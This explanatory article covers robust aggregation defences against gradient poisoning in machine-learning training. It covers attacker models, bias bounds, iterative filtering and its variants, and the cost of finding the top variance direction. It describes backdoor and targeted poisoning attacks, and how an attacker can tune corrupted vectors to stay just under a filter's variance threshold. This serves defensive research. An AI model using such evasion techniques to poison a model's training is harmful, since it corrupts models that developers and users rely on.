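# Near-linear-time randomised defences against gradient poisoning: how they work and what they guarantee

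## Poisoned gradients and the bias of an average

Gradient poisoning is an attack on the training of machine-learning models. At each training step, a program computes many vectors, one for each training example or participating machine, and uses their mean to update the model. An attacker who controls a few of these vectors can shift the mean, and with it the model. Robust aggregation defences replace the plain mean with an estimate whose error is provably bounded, whatever the bad vectors contain.

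Statisticians have worked on estimating a mean from partly corrupted data since the 1960s, when John Tukey and Peter Huber took up the problem. It has simple solutions for single numbers, but it stayed hard for long vectors for half a century. The methods with good error bounds took too long to run, and the error bounds of the fast methods grew with the length of the vector. Both problems matter for modern neural networks, whose gradients have millions or billions of entries. Newer randomised algorithms are designed to achieve a good error bound in not much more time than it takes to read the input, but how far they do so in ordinary training remains an open question.

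### Training as repeated averaging

A neural network is a function with d adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a training example. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, picks n examples at random, computes a gradient g for each, and moves the parameters w a small step against the average:

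w_new = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update many times. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) put d for modern models between 2²⁰ and 2⁴⁰, or about a million to a trillion.

In federated learning the data stay with the clients, which may be phones or hospitals, whereas in a single data centre one operator holds the data and computes all the gradients. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, describe the usual round, in which the server sends out the current model, each client trains it for a while on local data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes. The arithmetic is the same as in SGD, except that n is now the number of clients.

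An attacker can influence the average by planting poisoned examples in a training set gathered from the open web. This shifts the gradients in the attacker's favour but doesn't let the attacker choose each entry. A malicious client in federated learning can choose every entry, because it can send the server any d numbers. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that training with a plain weighted mean still converges when attackers can only falsify labels. The plain mean has no such guarantee against arbitrary vectors. Most of the theory assumes that attackers have full control of the vectors, since a defence that withstands this also withstands poisoned data.

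An attacker needs to control only a small share of the training samples or clients. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found it fairly practical to poison 1 to 5 per cent of the training samples. It also cites attacks on federated learning that succeed with as few as 5 per cent of the clients.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to wreck the model's accuracy in general. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify a particular class of inputs while behaving normally on the rest. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to err only when a planted trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. When Lee and colleagues plotted gradients from representative attacks of all three kinds, the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones. This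 supports using robust averaging as a generic defence, but the pattern is empirical, and Lee and colleagues concede that someone might achieve a malicious goal without biasing any single step by much.

### What the attacker may do

Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way. In the standard model of corruption, the attacker inspects n clean vectors, chooses any εn of them, and replaces those with arbitrary vectors. The defender receives the resulting list, which is called ε-corrupted, without knowing which entries are false. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call this the strong contamination model in their survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. They distinguish it from Huber's older model, in which the adversary adds outliers without seeing the clean data and cannot remove anything. Lee and colleagues cite Huber's model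 in their problem statement but then describe the stronger attacker.

The fraction ε must stay below one half. An attacker who controls half the samples can make the list an even mixture of two distributions, and it is then impossible to tell from the mixture which half is honest (Bahng and Zhang, 2026, *Robust Statistics*, MIT lecture notes).

The attacker knows the training procedure, the aggregation rule and its settings, and the distribution of the clean vectors. The malicious clients can collude and change tactics every round. In Lee and colleagues' version, only the defender's random choices stay hidden, and the attacker must work in polynomial time; Bahng and Zhang remove the limit on computation. If the aggregation rule involves no randomness, the attacker can run it in advance and tune the corruption to its exact output. The server is honest in all these models. Choudhary and colleagues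 also consider a less informed attacker, who has to guess the honest mean from the vectors the malicious clients would have sent if honest.

### Measuring the damage

The bias of an aggregator is the Euclidean distance between its output and the mean of the clean vectors. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so an error of 0.2 in each of d entries gives a bias of 0.2·√d.

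The more the clean vectors scatter, the further an attacker can push without standing out. The covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table, records this scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each vector entry, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. Σ also gives the variance of the vectors along any direction, meaning the variance of their projections onto a line in that direction. The largest of these variances is the spectral norm, ‖Σ‖₂, which equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and the direction in which it occurs is the top direction. The square root of the spectral norm, σ = √‖Σ‖₂, is a standard deviation in the same units as the gradients, and theorists state bias bounds as multiples of it.

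The spectral norm can be far smaller than the total variance. If a vector has a million independent entries, each with variance 1, then the variance is 1 in every direction and ‖Σ‖₂ = 1. The total variance is a million, so a typical vector lies about 1,000 from the mean.

Choudhary and colleagues measure bias from the mean of all n original vectors, including those the attacker later overwrote, while Lee and colleagues use the mean of only the vectors the attacker left alone. Removing a fraction ε of a set shifts its mean by at most √(ε/(1 − ε))·σ, or about 0.23σ for ε = 0.05, so the choice changes constants but not orders of magnitude.

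Proofs about robust aggregators usually rest on a condition called stability. A clean set S is (ε, δ)-stable if two things hold for every direction v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

- the mean of the subset differs from the mean of S by at most δ along v;
- the average squared deviation of the subset from the mean of S, along v, differs from ‖Σ‖₂ by at most δ²/ε.

In words, no small group of honest vectors may account for much of the mean or the variance. Lee and colleagues state the condition in this form. Every finite set is stable in this sense when ε is at most one half and δ is at least √(ε/(1 − ε))·σ. The bound on the shift of the mean gives the first part, and the second follows because the quantity on the left cannot exceed ‖Σ‖₂ for such ε. Diakonikolas and Kane need on the order of d/ε samples for a comparable statement, because they compare the samples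 with the unseen distribution behind them. No training step averages that many gradients. A guarantee for a training step therefore concerns the mean of the honest vectors that arrived, and does not cover how well that mean represents the wider population.

A running time of Õ(nd) grows in proportion to nd, up to logarithmic factors. This is near-linear time because the input consists of nd numbers. Ω marks a lower bound, so Ω(nd²) means at least of order nd².

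### Why the simple rules fail

An attacker can move the plain mean to any value by sending one vector. Suppose 99 of 100 clients send 1 for a given entry of the gradient. If the last client sends −10,099, the mean of that entry is −100. To make the mean −1,000,000, the last client would send −100,000,099.

Discarding vectors that lie too far from the rest gives little protection in high dimensions. If honest vectors have a million independent entries, each with variance 1, they lie about 1,000 from their mean, so any cut-off has to allow that distance. Honest vectors scatter in every direction, but an attacker with 5 per cent of the vectors can place them all at distance 1,000 in the same direction and move the mean by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Diakonikolas and Kane describe this as a conspiracy of outliers, because the corrupted vectors do the damage together although none is unusual on its own.

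A second repair works entry by entry. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each entry and averages the rest. The attacker can no longer make an entry of the result arbitrarily large, but can still shift it. Suppose that if every client were honest, 92 of 100 would send 0 in some entry, four would send 5 and four would send −5, and that the server trims four values from each end. Four clients that would have sent 0 now send 5, which does not look odd because honest clients send 5 as well. The server receives 88 zeros, eight 5s and four −5s. It drops four of the 5s and all of the −5s, and the average of the remaining 92 values is 20/92, about 0.217, whereas the honest mean was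 0.

Suppose the same four clients do this in every entry, while the honest 5s and −5s come from different clients in different entries. For a million entries, the bias is 0.217 × √1,000,000, or 217. Along the diagonal, the direction that weights all entries equally, the malicious vectors are 5,000 away from the honest mean, while the honest vectors scatter by about 1.4. The attack is easy to detect in that direction, but a rule that treats each entry separately does not use this information.

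Choudhary and colleagues explain that, in general, an attacker can shift each entry by an amount of order √ε times that entry's standard deviation, for a total bias of order √(εd)·σ over d entries. Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound of the same order on the worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors). The University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) shows that the median's error per entry is only of order ε if the clean vectors are Gaussian. Even then, the total error is of order ε√d, which still grows with the dimension.

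Yin and colleagues' proof that their two rules are order-optimal seems to clash with this, but it explicitly leaves out the dependence on d. They also assumed a bound on the total variance of the gradient. Zhu and colleagues point out that for a standard Gaussian, the total variance already contains a factor of d, which the spectral norm of the covariance matrix does not.

### The best possible bound

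Some bias is unavoidable, even for single numbers. Suppose that 96 of 100 values are 0 and four are 5. An attacker who controls 4 per cent of the list may have changed four honest values from 0 to 5, in which case the right answer is 0. Or there may have been no attack and the honest distribution has a thin tail that includes 5, in which case the right answer is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96. Any method returns the same output in both cases because the list is the same, so its output is off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

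If ε is the 4 per cent and σ² is the variance limit, the construction puts a fraction ε of the values at distance σ/√ε. This moves the mean by ε·σ/√ε = √ε·σ. The variance is ε·σ²/ε minus the square of the mean, which is (1 − ε)σ². Pushing the values further out would move the mean more, but it would break the variance limit and give the defender grounds for suspicion. The distance σ/√ε is about as far out as a fraction ε of legitimate values can lie. *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (University of Washington, 2025) gives the proof, which extends directly to vectors because the attacker can use a single direction and leave the others alone.

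The attacker cannot do better than this order. Suppose a second list differs from the clean values in at most a fraction ε of places, and neither list has variance above σ². Only the places where the lists differ contribute to the gap Δ between their means. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this contribution is at most √ε times the root-mean-square difference between the lists, which is itself at most 2σ + Δ. So Δ ≤ √ε·(2σ + Δ), which rearranges to Δ ≤ 2√ε·σ/(1 − √ε). When ε is 0.04, this bound is 0.5σ.

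The argument works along any line, including the one that joins the means of two sets of vectors, so the bound does not depend on the dimension d. If a defender can alter at most εn of the received vectors so that the spectral norm of the result is at most σ², the mean of the altered list lies within order √ε·σ of the clean mean. The two lists may differ in a fraction 2ε of places, but this changes the bound only by a constant factor. Bahng and Zhang use this to show that an exhaustive search would reach the optimal bound in time exponential in n. Filtering, which repeatedly removes vectors that lie far out along the top direction, reaches it in polynomial time.

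The √ε rate comes from assuming only that the variance is bounded. An attacker can introduce less error when the distribution has thinner tails, and for Gaussians the best possible error falls to order ε. Gradients are not guaranteed to have thin tails, so the usual target is √ε·σ.

### Weak and strong aggregators

Choudhary et al. and Lee et al. classify aggregators by whether the bias bound, as a multiple of σ, grows with the dimension d. The bound grows like √d for weak aggregators and does not depend on d for strong ones.

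| Aggregator | Class | Bias bound in Choudhary and colleagues | Bias bound in Lee and colleagues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (per entry) | weak | Õ(√(εd))·σ | Õ(√d)·σ | Õ(nd) |
| Trimmed mean (per entry) | weak | Õ(√(εd))·σ | Õ(√d)·σ | Õ(nd) |
| Geometric median | weak | Õ(√(εd))·σ | Õ(√d)·σ | Õ(nd) |
| Filtering | strong | Õ(√ε)·σ | Õ(1)·σ | Õ(εnd³) |
| No-regret (gradual re-weighting) | strong | Õ(√ε)·σ | Õ(1)·σ | Õ((n + d³)·d) |
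| Sum-of-squares (convex programming) | strong | Õ(√ε)·σ | Õ(1)·σ | polynomial in n and d |
| Tukey median | strong | Õ(√ε)·σ | Õ(1)·σ | NP-hard in d |
| RandEigen (randomised filtering) | strong | not listed | Õ(1)·σ | Õ(nd) |

The two bias columns differ by a factor of √ε throughout, because Lee and colleagues treat ε as a fixed constant and absorb it. This doesn't affect comparisons across dimensions, but it does matter for judging optimality. A bound of order √ε approaches zero as the attacker's share does, while an Õ(1) bound guarantees only that the bias does not grow with d. RandEigen, the aggregator that Lee and colleagues propose, has the weaker guarantee, and the constant in their theorem rises as ε falls.

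When n is smaller than d, the gap between weak and strong aggregators is at most of order √n, not √d. Lee and colleagues compute Σ from the clean vectors actually received, and n vectors can vary around their mean in at most n − 1 independent directions. The variances of all the entries therefore add up to at most (n − 1)·‖Σ‖₂, which caps the bias of the trimmed mean at order √(εn)·σ. With 100 clients, the gap is a factor of about ten, constants aside. Lee and colleagues describe weak aggregators as potentially many orders of magnitude worse, because they take d to be typically above 2³⁰, which makes √d more than 32,768. However, σ itself can grow with d. If a million entries each have variance 1 and the vectors vary in only 99 directions, the top direction has variance at least 10,101, so σ is at least 100. A bound "independent of dimension" is a multiple of σ that doesn't depend on d, but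 the bound can still grow with d through σ. Choudhary and colleagues note that the spectral norm may depend on d.

Long running times kept strong aggregators out of practical use. For a small model with d = 2²⁰, the factor d³ alone is 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion operations per training step. In the table as printed, RandEigen is the only strong aggregator that runs in near-linear time, and Lee and colleagues claim it is the first. Zhu and colleagues had already remarked in 2022 that filtering and no-regret methods could run in near-linear time, with no loss in the statistical rate, if they used faster solvers published in 2019. Neither Choudhary and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues list those versions.

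## Removing outliers along the direction of greatest variance

Iterative filtering is the basic strong aggregator. It removes vectors that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance until that variance is plausible for clean data, then returns the plain mean of the rest. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea to earlier work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data. That work used a hard cut-off, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

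*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) was an early application of this method to gradients. Its proof needed an error bound that holds for all parameter values at once, because malicious machines can make one training step depend on earlier ones. A guarantee about the honest vectors that arrived doesn't need such a bound, because it holds for any set of honest vectors.

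### The steps of the filter

The filter takes the received vectors and a threshold, which is a multiple k of the clean variance σ². It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean of the vectors still on the list.
2. Find the top direction v and the variance along it.
3. If that variance is at most kσ², return the mean and stop.
4. Give each vector x a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along v, which is (v · (x − mean))².
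5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 1.

The server removes the highest-scoring vector with probability 1, so every round removes at least one vector. Lee and colleagues point out that the server has to recompute the top direction each round. An attacker can spread the corrupted vectors over several perpendicular directions, and a vector far out along one of them may score near zero along the others.

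### Why a shifted mean adds variance

Suppose the corrupted vectors make up a fraction ε of the list and shift its mean by Δ. They must then lie at an average distance of Δ/ε from the clean mean in the direction of the shift, so they add at least ε · (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the average squared distance. An attacker who shifts the mean by 1 using 10 per cent of the vectors adds about 10 to the variance. With 1 per cent, the same shift adds about 100.

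This gives the defender a test that works without knowing which vectors are corrupt. Let D be the distance between the mean of the corrupted vectors and the mean of the clean vectors on the list. The variance of the whole list along the line between these two means is at least ε(1 − ε)D², and the mean of the whole list lies εD from the clean one. If the variance is at most kσ² in every direction, it follows that

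εD ≤ √(kε/(1 − ε)) · σ.

For k = 9 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is σ. The list is also missing the clean vectors that the attacker overwrote, and stability limits the effect of this to another √(ε/(1 − ε))·σ, or 0.33σ. The total bound is 1.33σ, and in general it is of order √ε·σ for a fixed k. Diakonikolas and Kane call this a certificate and note that every known robust mean estimator relies on some version of it.

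### A worked example

In one example, 90 of 100 vectors are clean, with mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction. The attacker places the other ten at distance 10 along the same direction. The mean moves to 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the variance becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 − 1² = 9.9, which is above a threshold of 9. No other direction in this example has a larger variance, so the filter picks this one.

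Each corrupted vector lies 9 from the current mean and scores 81. The clean vectors score 2 on average, with 1 from their own variance and 1 from the shift of the mean. If no clean vector scores above 81, the filter removes all ten corrupted vectors with certainty and 90 × 2/81, or about 2.2, clean ones in expectation. It is most likely to remove clean vectors on the far side from the attacker, which leaves a small bias. If the clean values are symmetric around 0, the mean of the remaining vectors is about 0.025. The variance returns to about 1, and the filter stops.

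The result depends on squaring the distances. Lee and colleagues describe the randomised filter as scoring each vector by its unsquared distance along the top direction. With that score, a corrupted vector in the example scores 9 and a clean one averages about 1.17, if the clean values are Gaussian. The round still removes the ten corrupted vectors, but also about 12 clean ones.

With plain distances, a fraction ε of corrupted vectors at distance D contributes εD to the average score, while the clean vectors contribute about σ. The corrupted vectors therefore dominate only when the shift εD exceeds about σ. With squared distances, the contributions are εD² and about σ², so the corrupted vectors dominate once the shift exceeds about √ε·σ, which is the optimal order.

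### Why the clean vectors survive

The certificate applies to the final list only if the filter has not removed too many clean vectors. Let V be the variance along the top direction in a round where the filter has not yet stopped, so V > kσ². The scores of all n vectors add up to nV, and those of the clean vectors add up to at most n(σ² + εV), where the first term comes from their own scatter and the second from the shift of the mean. The clean vectors' share of the total is therefore at most σ²/V + ε, which is less than 1/k + ε. For k = 9 and ε = 0.1, they account for at most about 21 per cent of the total score.

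Since the probability of removal is proportional to the score, the filter removes more corrupted vectors than clean ones on average in every such round, as long as most of the clean vectors are still there. Diakonikolas and Kane use this to prove a guarantee by tracking the number of clean vectors missing from the list plus the number of corrupted vectors still on it. This total starts at 2εn, its expected value never rises from one round to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching three times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 2/3, the list never lacks more than 6εn clean vectors, and the certificate gives a final bias of order √ε·σ.

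Diakonikolas and Kane also give a version that sets all but the εn highest scores to zero. In the worked example, it would remove the ten corrupted vectors and no clean ones. This helps when the defender knows the clean variance almost exactly and puts the threshold just above it. The ordinary scatter of the clean vectors would then make up most of the total score but have little effect on the εn highest scores. For Gaussian-like data with known variance, the bias falls to order ε·√log(1/ε).

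*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) extends the analysis from the received vectors to the distribution from which the uncorrupted vectors are drawn. It proves that a sample from any distribution with bounded covariance very probably contains a large stable subset, so the standard filter achieves near-optimal statistical error without modification.

### Random removal, re-weighting and no-regret

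The proof fixes each vector's probability of removal but doesn't require the removals to be independent. The server can draw a separate random number for each vector, and a careful analysis then shows that the chance of failure falls exponentially in εn. It can also draw a single number between zero and the highest score and remove every vector that scores above it. Using a single number makes both bad outcomes and unusually good ones more likely. Diakonikolas and Kane cite experiments on real data in which randomised filtering typically needed only a few rounds.

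Re-weighting removes the randomness from the procedure. Each vector starts with weight 1, and in each round the server multiplies its weight by 1 minus the ratio of its score to the highest score. A vector at half the distance of the farthest one loses a quarter of its weight. The corrupted vectors lose at least as much weight as the clean ones in every round, so the method cannot fail by chance. However, Diakonikolas and Kane warn that it may need about εn rounds in practice as well as in theory. An attacker can slow it down by placing vectors at distances 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each round then eliminates the farthest vector and reduces the next farthest one's weight by only about 1 per cent.

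Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, derive a similar filter from the theory of online learning. In each round, a player spreads weights over n options and then learns each option's loss. The player's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Multiplicative weights, a standard rule, keeps the average regret low by shrinking each option's weight in proportion to its loss.

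Hopkins and colleagues treat the received vectors as the options and their squared scores as the losses. The weighted average loss in each round is then the variance along the direction the server has found. Fixed equal weights on the clean vectors would have had a low loss, apart from a term for the shifted mean that the proof also bounds. The algorithm's average loss must therefore also be low, so the top variance was small in at least one round. The server returns the weighted mean from the round with the smallest top variance.

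For ε up to 1/10, the proof guarantees a top variance of at most 60σ² in that round, where σ² is a bound on the clean variance that the server must be given. The server also caps each vector's weight at 1/((1 − ε)n) after every round so that a few vectors cannot dominate the mean.

The regret bound requires bounded scores, so the server must first discard extremely distant vectors. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) explains that an attacker could otherwise make the losses arbitrarily large. After this pruning, Hopkins and colleagues' constants give 160d rounds and a total running time of Õ(nd²). In gradient averaging, where n is usually far smaller than d, this worst-case count is much higher than the εn rounds that *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* proves sufficient for data with bounded covariance. That result also covers any corrupted fraction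 below one half. The regret argument mainly simplifies the proof, and Hopkins and colleagues also use it to analyse several other algorithms.

### The variance threshold

All of these methods assume the defender knows the clean variance σ² or an upper bound on it. Choudhary and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both give a range of √20 (about 4.5) to 9 for the multiple k. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) applies a randomised filter to estimates from many machines and stops at 18 times an upper bound on the clean variance.

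An attacker who knows the threshold can place the corrupted vectors so that the variance stays just below it. Lee and colleagues warn that a cautiously high threshold invites such an attack. If the attacker puts a fraction ε of the vectors at a single point, the largest shift that the filter accepts is

√(ε(k − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · σ.

For ε = 0.1, the accepted shift is 0.63σ at k = √20, 0.95σ at k = 9 and 1.38σ at k = 18. It grows roughly with the square root of the threshold, so overestimating the clean variance by a factor of 100 allows a shift about ten times as large. If the defender underestimates the variance and sets the threshold below its true value, the filter keeps removing clean vectors after all the corrupted ones are gone, until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

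Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from a small set of clean samples. Lee and colleagues object that the defender may not have any. Gradients also change as the model learns, so computing the threshold in advance for every step would require a complete training run on clean data.

In high dimensions, the estimate depends on the number of vectors sampled, even if all of them are clean. In the earlier example of a million entries with variance 1, the top variance of 100 vectors was at least about 10,100. A sample of 20 vectors varies in at most 19 directions, so its top variance is at least 1,000,000/19, or about 52,600. If the entries are independent, the samples' actual top variances are close to these minimums. A defender who estimates the variance from 20 clean vectors and applies it to a training step with 100 would therefore set the threshold about five times too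 high. At k = 9 and ε = 0.1, the accepted shift would rise from 0.95σ to about 2.3σ.

The defender can also search for the right variance bound. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* includes an adaptive filter that starts from lower and upper limits on the variance and adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) also covers choosing the covariance bound adaptively. Lee and colleagues instead stop filtering when the largest variance stabilises between rounds, though their method still takes ε as an input.

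### Filtering without a variance bound

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) removes the threshold. Its covariance-bound-agnostic filter (CAF) needs only the vectors and an upper limit f < n/2 on the number of corrupted ones. It uses the re-weighting rule with squared scores. In each round, the server computes the weighted mean and the top variance, and stores the mean if the variance is the smallest so far. It stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f and returns the stored mean.

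The proof is by contradiction. Each round reduces at least one weight to zero, so the procedure must end after at most 2f + 1 rounds. In any round where the top variance exceeds 2n(n − f)/(n − 2f)² times the clean variance (about 2.8 times for n = 100 and f = 10), the corrupted vectors lose at least as much weight as the clean ones. The corrupted vectors start with a total weight of f, so if this happened in every round, the combined loss would be at most 2f. The total weight would then never fall below n − 2f, and the procedure would never end. The top variance must therefore be at or below this threshold in at least one round. The server does not identify that round, but the smallest top variance across all rounds must also be at or below the threshold.

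The resulting bound on the bias is √κ·σ, with

κ = (6f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

σ² is the largest variance of the n − f honest vectors along any direction. The table gives the bound for 100 vectors, next to the optimal rate without its constant factor.

| Limit f on corrupted vectors, out of 100 | CAF's bias bound | √ε·σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25σ | 0.10σ |
| 5 | 0.59σ | 0.22σ |
| 10 | 0.92σ | 0.32σ |
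| 20 | 1.63σ | 0.45σ |
| 40 | 6.00σ | 0.63σ |

For small ε the bound is about 2.4·√ε·σ, so CAF reaches the optimal order. The bound becomes much looser as f approaches n/2. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses CAF to remove a factor of up to √d from guarantees stated in terms of total variance. The gain is largest when the clean vectors vary about equally in all directions.

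CAF seems to contradict Choudhary and colleagues, who write that a defender must at least assume an upper bound on the clean variance. The difference is that a defender using CAF knows the bias is at most a certain multiple of σ, but doesn't know σ. If the honest gradients scatter widely in some training step, the permitted bias is large and the defender cannot tell. CAF also keeps removing weight until about 2f is gone, even when nobody is attacking.

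Allouah and colleagues tested CAF on two sets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using a network of 431,080 parameters. Training involved ten honest clients and up to five malicious ones, with noise added to protect the clients' data. When the malicious clients flipped their data labels, the model trained with CAF reached about 90 per cent accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. The trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median reached little more than 50 per cent at best. When the malicious clients reversed the signs of their gradients, accuracy with CAF was close to 80 per cent, again the best result. All the attacks tested predate CAF, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

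CAF still requires an upper limit, f, on the number of corrupted vectors. A defender who sets f = 20 to be safe gets the guarantee for 20, even if only five clients are malicious. Some filters avoid this by using a variance bound instead. The basic filter in *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* takes only the vectors and a variance bound as inputs, although its proof assumes a corrupted fraction below 1/12. The adaptive version searches for the variance bound but needs the corrupted fraction as an input.

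No method can guarantee a bias of order √ε·σ without knowing something about either ε or σ. The earlier list of 96 zeros and four 5s shows why. If the 5s are corrupt, the honest values have no variance, so the bound is zero and the method must return exactly 0. If nobody has attacked, ε = 0, so the bound is again zero and the method must return 0.2. The method receives the same list in both cases, so it cannot meet both requirements.

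CAF also does not run in near-linear time. Its direct form takes time of order f(nd² + d³). In their experiments, Allouah and colleagues used a faster variant that approximates the top direction, which takes time of order fnd·log d and has the same bias bound up to constants. But if the attacker controls a fixed fraction ε of the vectors, f grows with n, and the running time is of order εn²d·log d. With 1,000 vectors and f = 100, the server may have to find the top direction about 200 times in one training step.

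## The cost of finding the direction of greatest variance

Each round of filtering begins by searching for the direction of greatest variance, which takes up nearly all of the running time. The search time differs enormously between methods. The counts below are for n = 100 vectors with d = 2¹⁸ (262,144) entries each. These sizes are close to those in Choudhary and colleagues' smallest experiments, which used 100 clients and networks of 320,000 parameters.

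### From the full covariance matrix to inner products

The textbook method builds the covariance matrix Σ and computes its full eigendecomposition, which lists d perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors) and the variance along each (the eigenvalues). This takes on the order of d³ operations, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ when d = 2¹⁸. At four bytes per entry, Σ takes up about 275 GB, whereas the 100 vectors fit into 105 MB. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that one processor core needs about 150 seconds to find the top direction when d is 10,000. If the time grows in proportion to d³, one round at d = 2¹⁸ would take about a month.

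Most of that work is wasted, because with 100 vectors at most 99 of the 262,144 eigenvalues can differ from zero.

A smaller matrix holds the same information. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the received vectors minus their mean, so that Σ = XᵀX/n. The server computes G = XXᵀ/n instead, an n × n table of the inner products between every pair of rows, divided by n. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then

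Σ(Xᵀu) = Xᵀ(XXᵀu)/n = Xᵀ(Gu) = λ · Xᵀu,

so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of Σ with the same eigenvalue. The two matrices share all their non-zero eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue of the small one is the top variance. The result is exact, apart from rounding. Filling the table takes n²d multiplications, or 2.6 × 10⁹, and decomposing it takes about n³, or a million. At the speed implied by the 150-second estimate, this is less than half a second of work.

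The filter uses only the scores, so it can run without computing the top direction. If u has length 1, the squared distance of vector i from the mean along the top direction is nλuᵢ².

| Method | Operations | For n = 100, d = 2¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition of Σ | d³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Building Σ | nd² | 6.9 × 10¹² |
| Power iteration with a stored Σ | d² per step | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ per step |
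| Matrix of inner products | n²d | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Power iteration with the data matrix | 2nd per step | 5.2 × 10⁷ per step |

According to Lee and colleagues, each round of ordinary filtering takes d³ operations with an exact eigendecomposition and d² log d with an approximate one. Both figures assume that the server works with the d × d matrix, but it doesn't have to.

### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the top direction by repeated multiplication. Applied to the data matrix, it works as follows:

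1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute the inner product of v with each row of X. This gives n numbers, the positions of the received vectors along v relative to their mean.
3. Multiply each row by its number and add up the results.
4. Rescale the sum to length 1, call it v, and go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 each take nd multiplications. Together they multiply v by XᵀX, which is n times Σ, without the server ever building Σ.

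v turns towards the top direction because each pass multiplies its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. After k passes, the ratio of the component along the second eigenvector to the component along the first has been multiplied by (λ₂/λ₁)ᵏ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues. Ten passes shrink this ratio about 1,000-fold if λ₂ is half of λ₁, but by less than 10 per cent if λ₂ is 99 per cent of λ₁.

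The starting vector has to be random because a vector exactly perpendicular to the top direction would never turn towards it. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along the top direction, here 1/512, and the repeated multiplication amplifies that component.

### How many passes it takes

How many passes the server needs depends on whether it wants the top direction or only a direction with nearly the top variance. Del Corso (1995), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, proved that no bound on the error in the direction can hold for all matrices. For any fixed number of passes, the output is still almost perpendicular to the top direction on some matrices whose other eigenvalues all lie extremely close to the largest.

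The top variance is much easier to estimate than its direction. Del Corso contrasts the negative result with a 1992 theorem by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski, which bounds the relative error in the largest eigenvalue by a term of order ln(d)/k for every matrix. The two results are compatible because when the first two eigenvalues are nearly equal, any mixture of their directions also has nearly the top variance. *Estimating the largest eigenvalue of a positive definite matrix* (O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft, 1979) had already shown that a few passes often give a good estimate of the top variance, even for large matrices on which the direction converges slowly.

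Oveis Gharan (2019), in *Lecture 15*, a set of course notes that Choudhary and colleagues cite, gives an explicit bound. For any tolerance α between 0 and 1, the variance along v after k passes is, with constant probability, at least

λ₁(1 − α) / (1 + 10d(1 − α)²ᵏ).

The proof separates the eigenvalues that are at least (1 − α)λ₁ from the smaller ones. After enough passes, the smaller ones contribute almost nothing to v, so v lies almost entirely in directions whose variance is at least (1 − α)λ₁. For d = 2¹⁸, the formula guarantees 89 per cent of the top variance after 92 passes, and just under half of it after 14. The number of passes needed grows like log(d)/α and does not depend on the gap between eigenvalues.

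The Lanczos method needs fewer passes than power iteration because it keeps all the intermediate vectors and finds the combination of them with the greatest variance. *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm* (Parlett, Simon and Stringer, 1982) describes it as especially efficient for large matrices when the accuracy requirements are low. *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Stronger and Faster Approximate Singular Value Decomposition* (Musco and Musco, 2015) gives the first bound for a method of this family that doesn't depend on the gaps between singular values. The method needs on the order of log(d)/√α passes.

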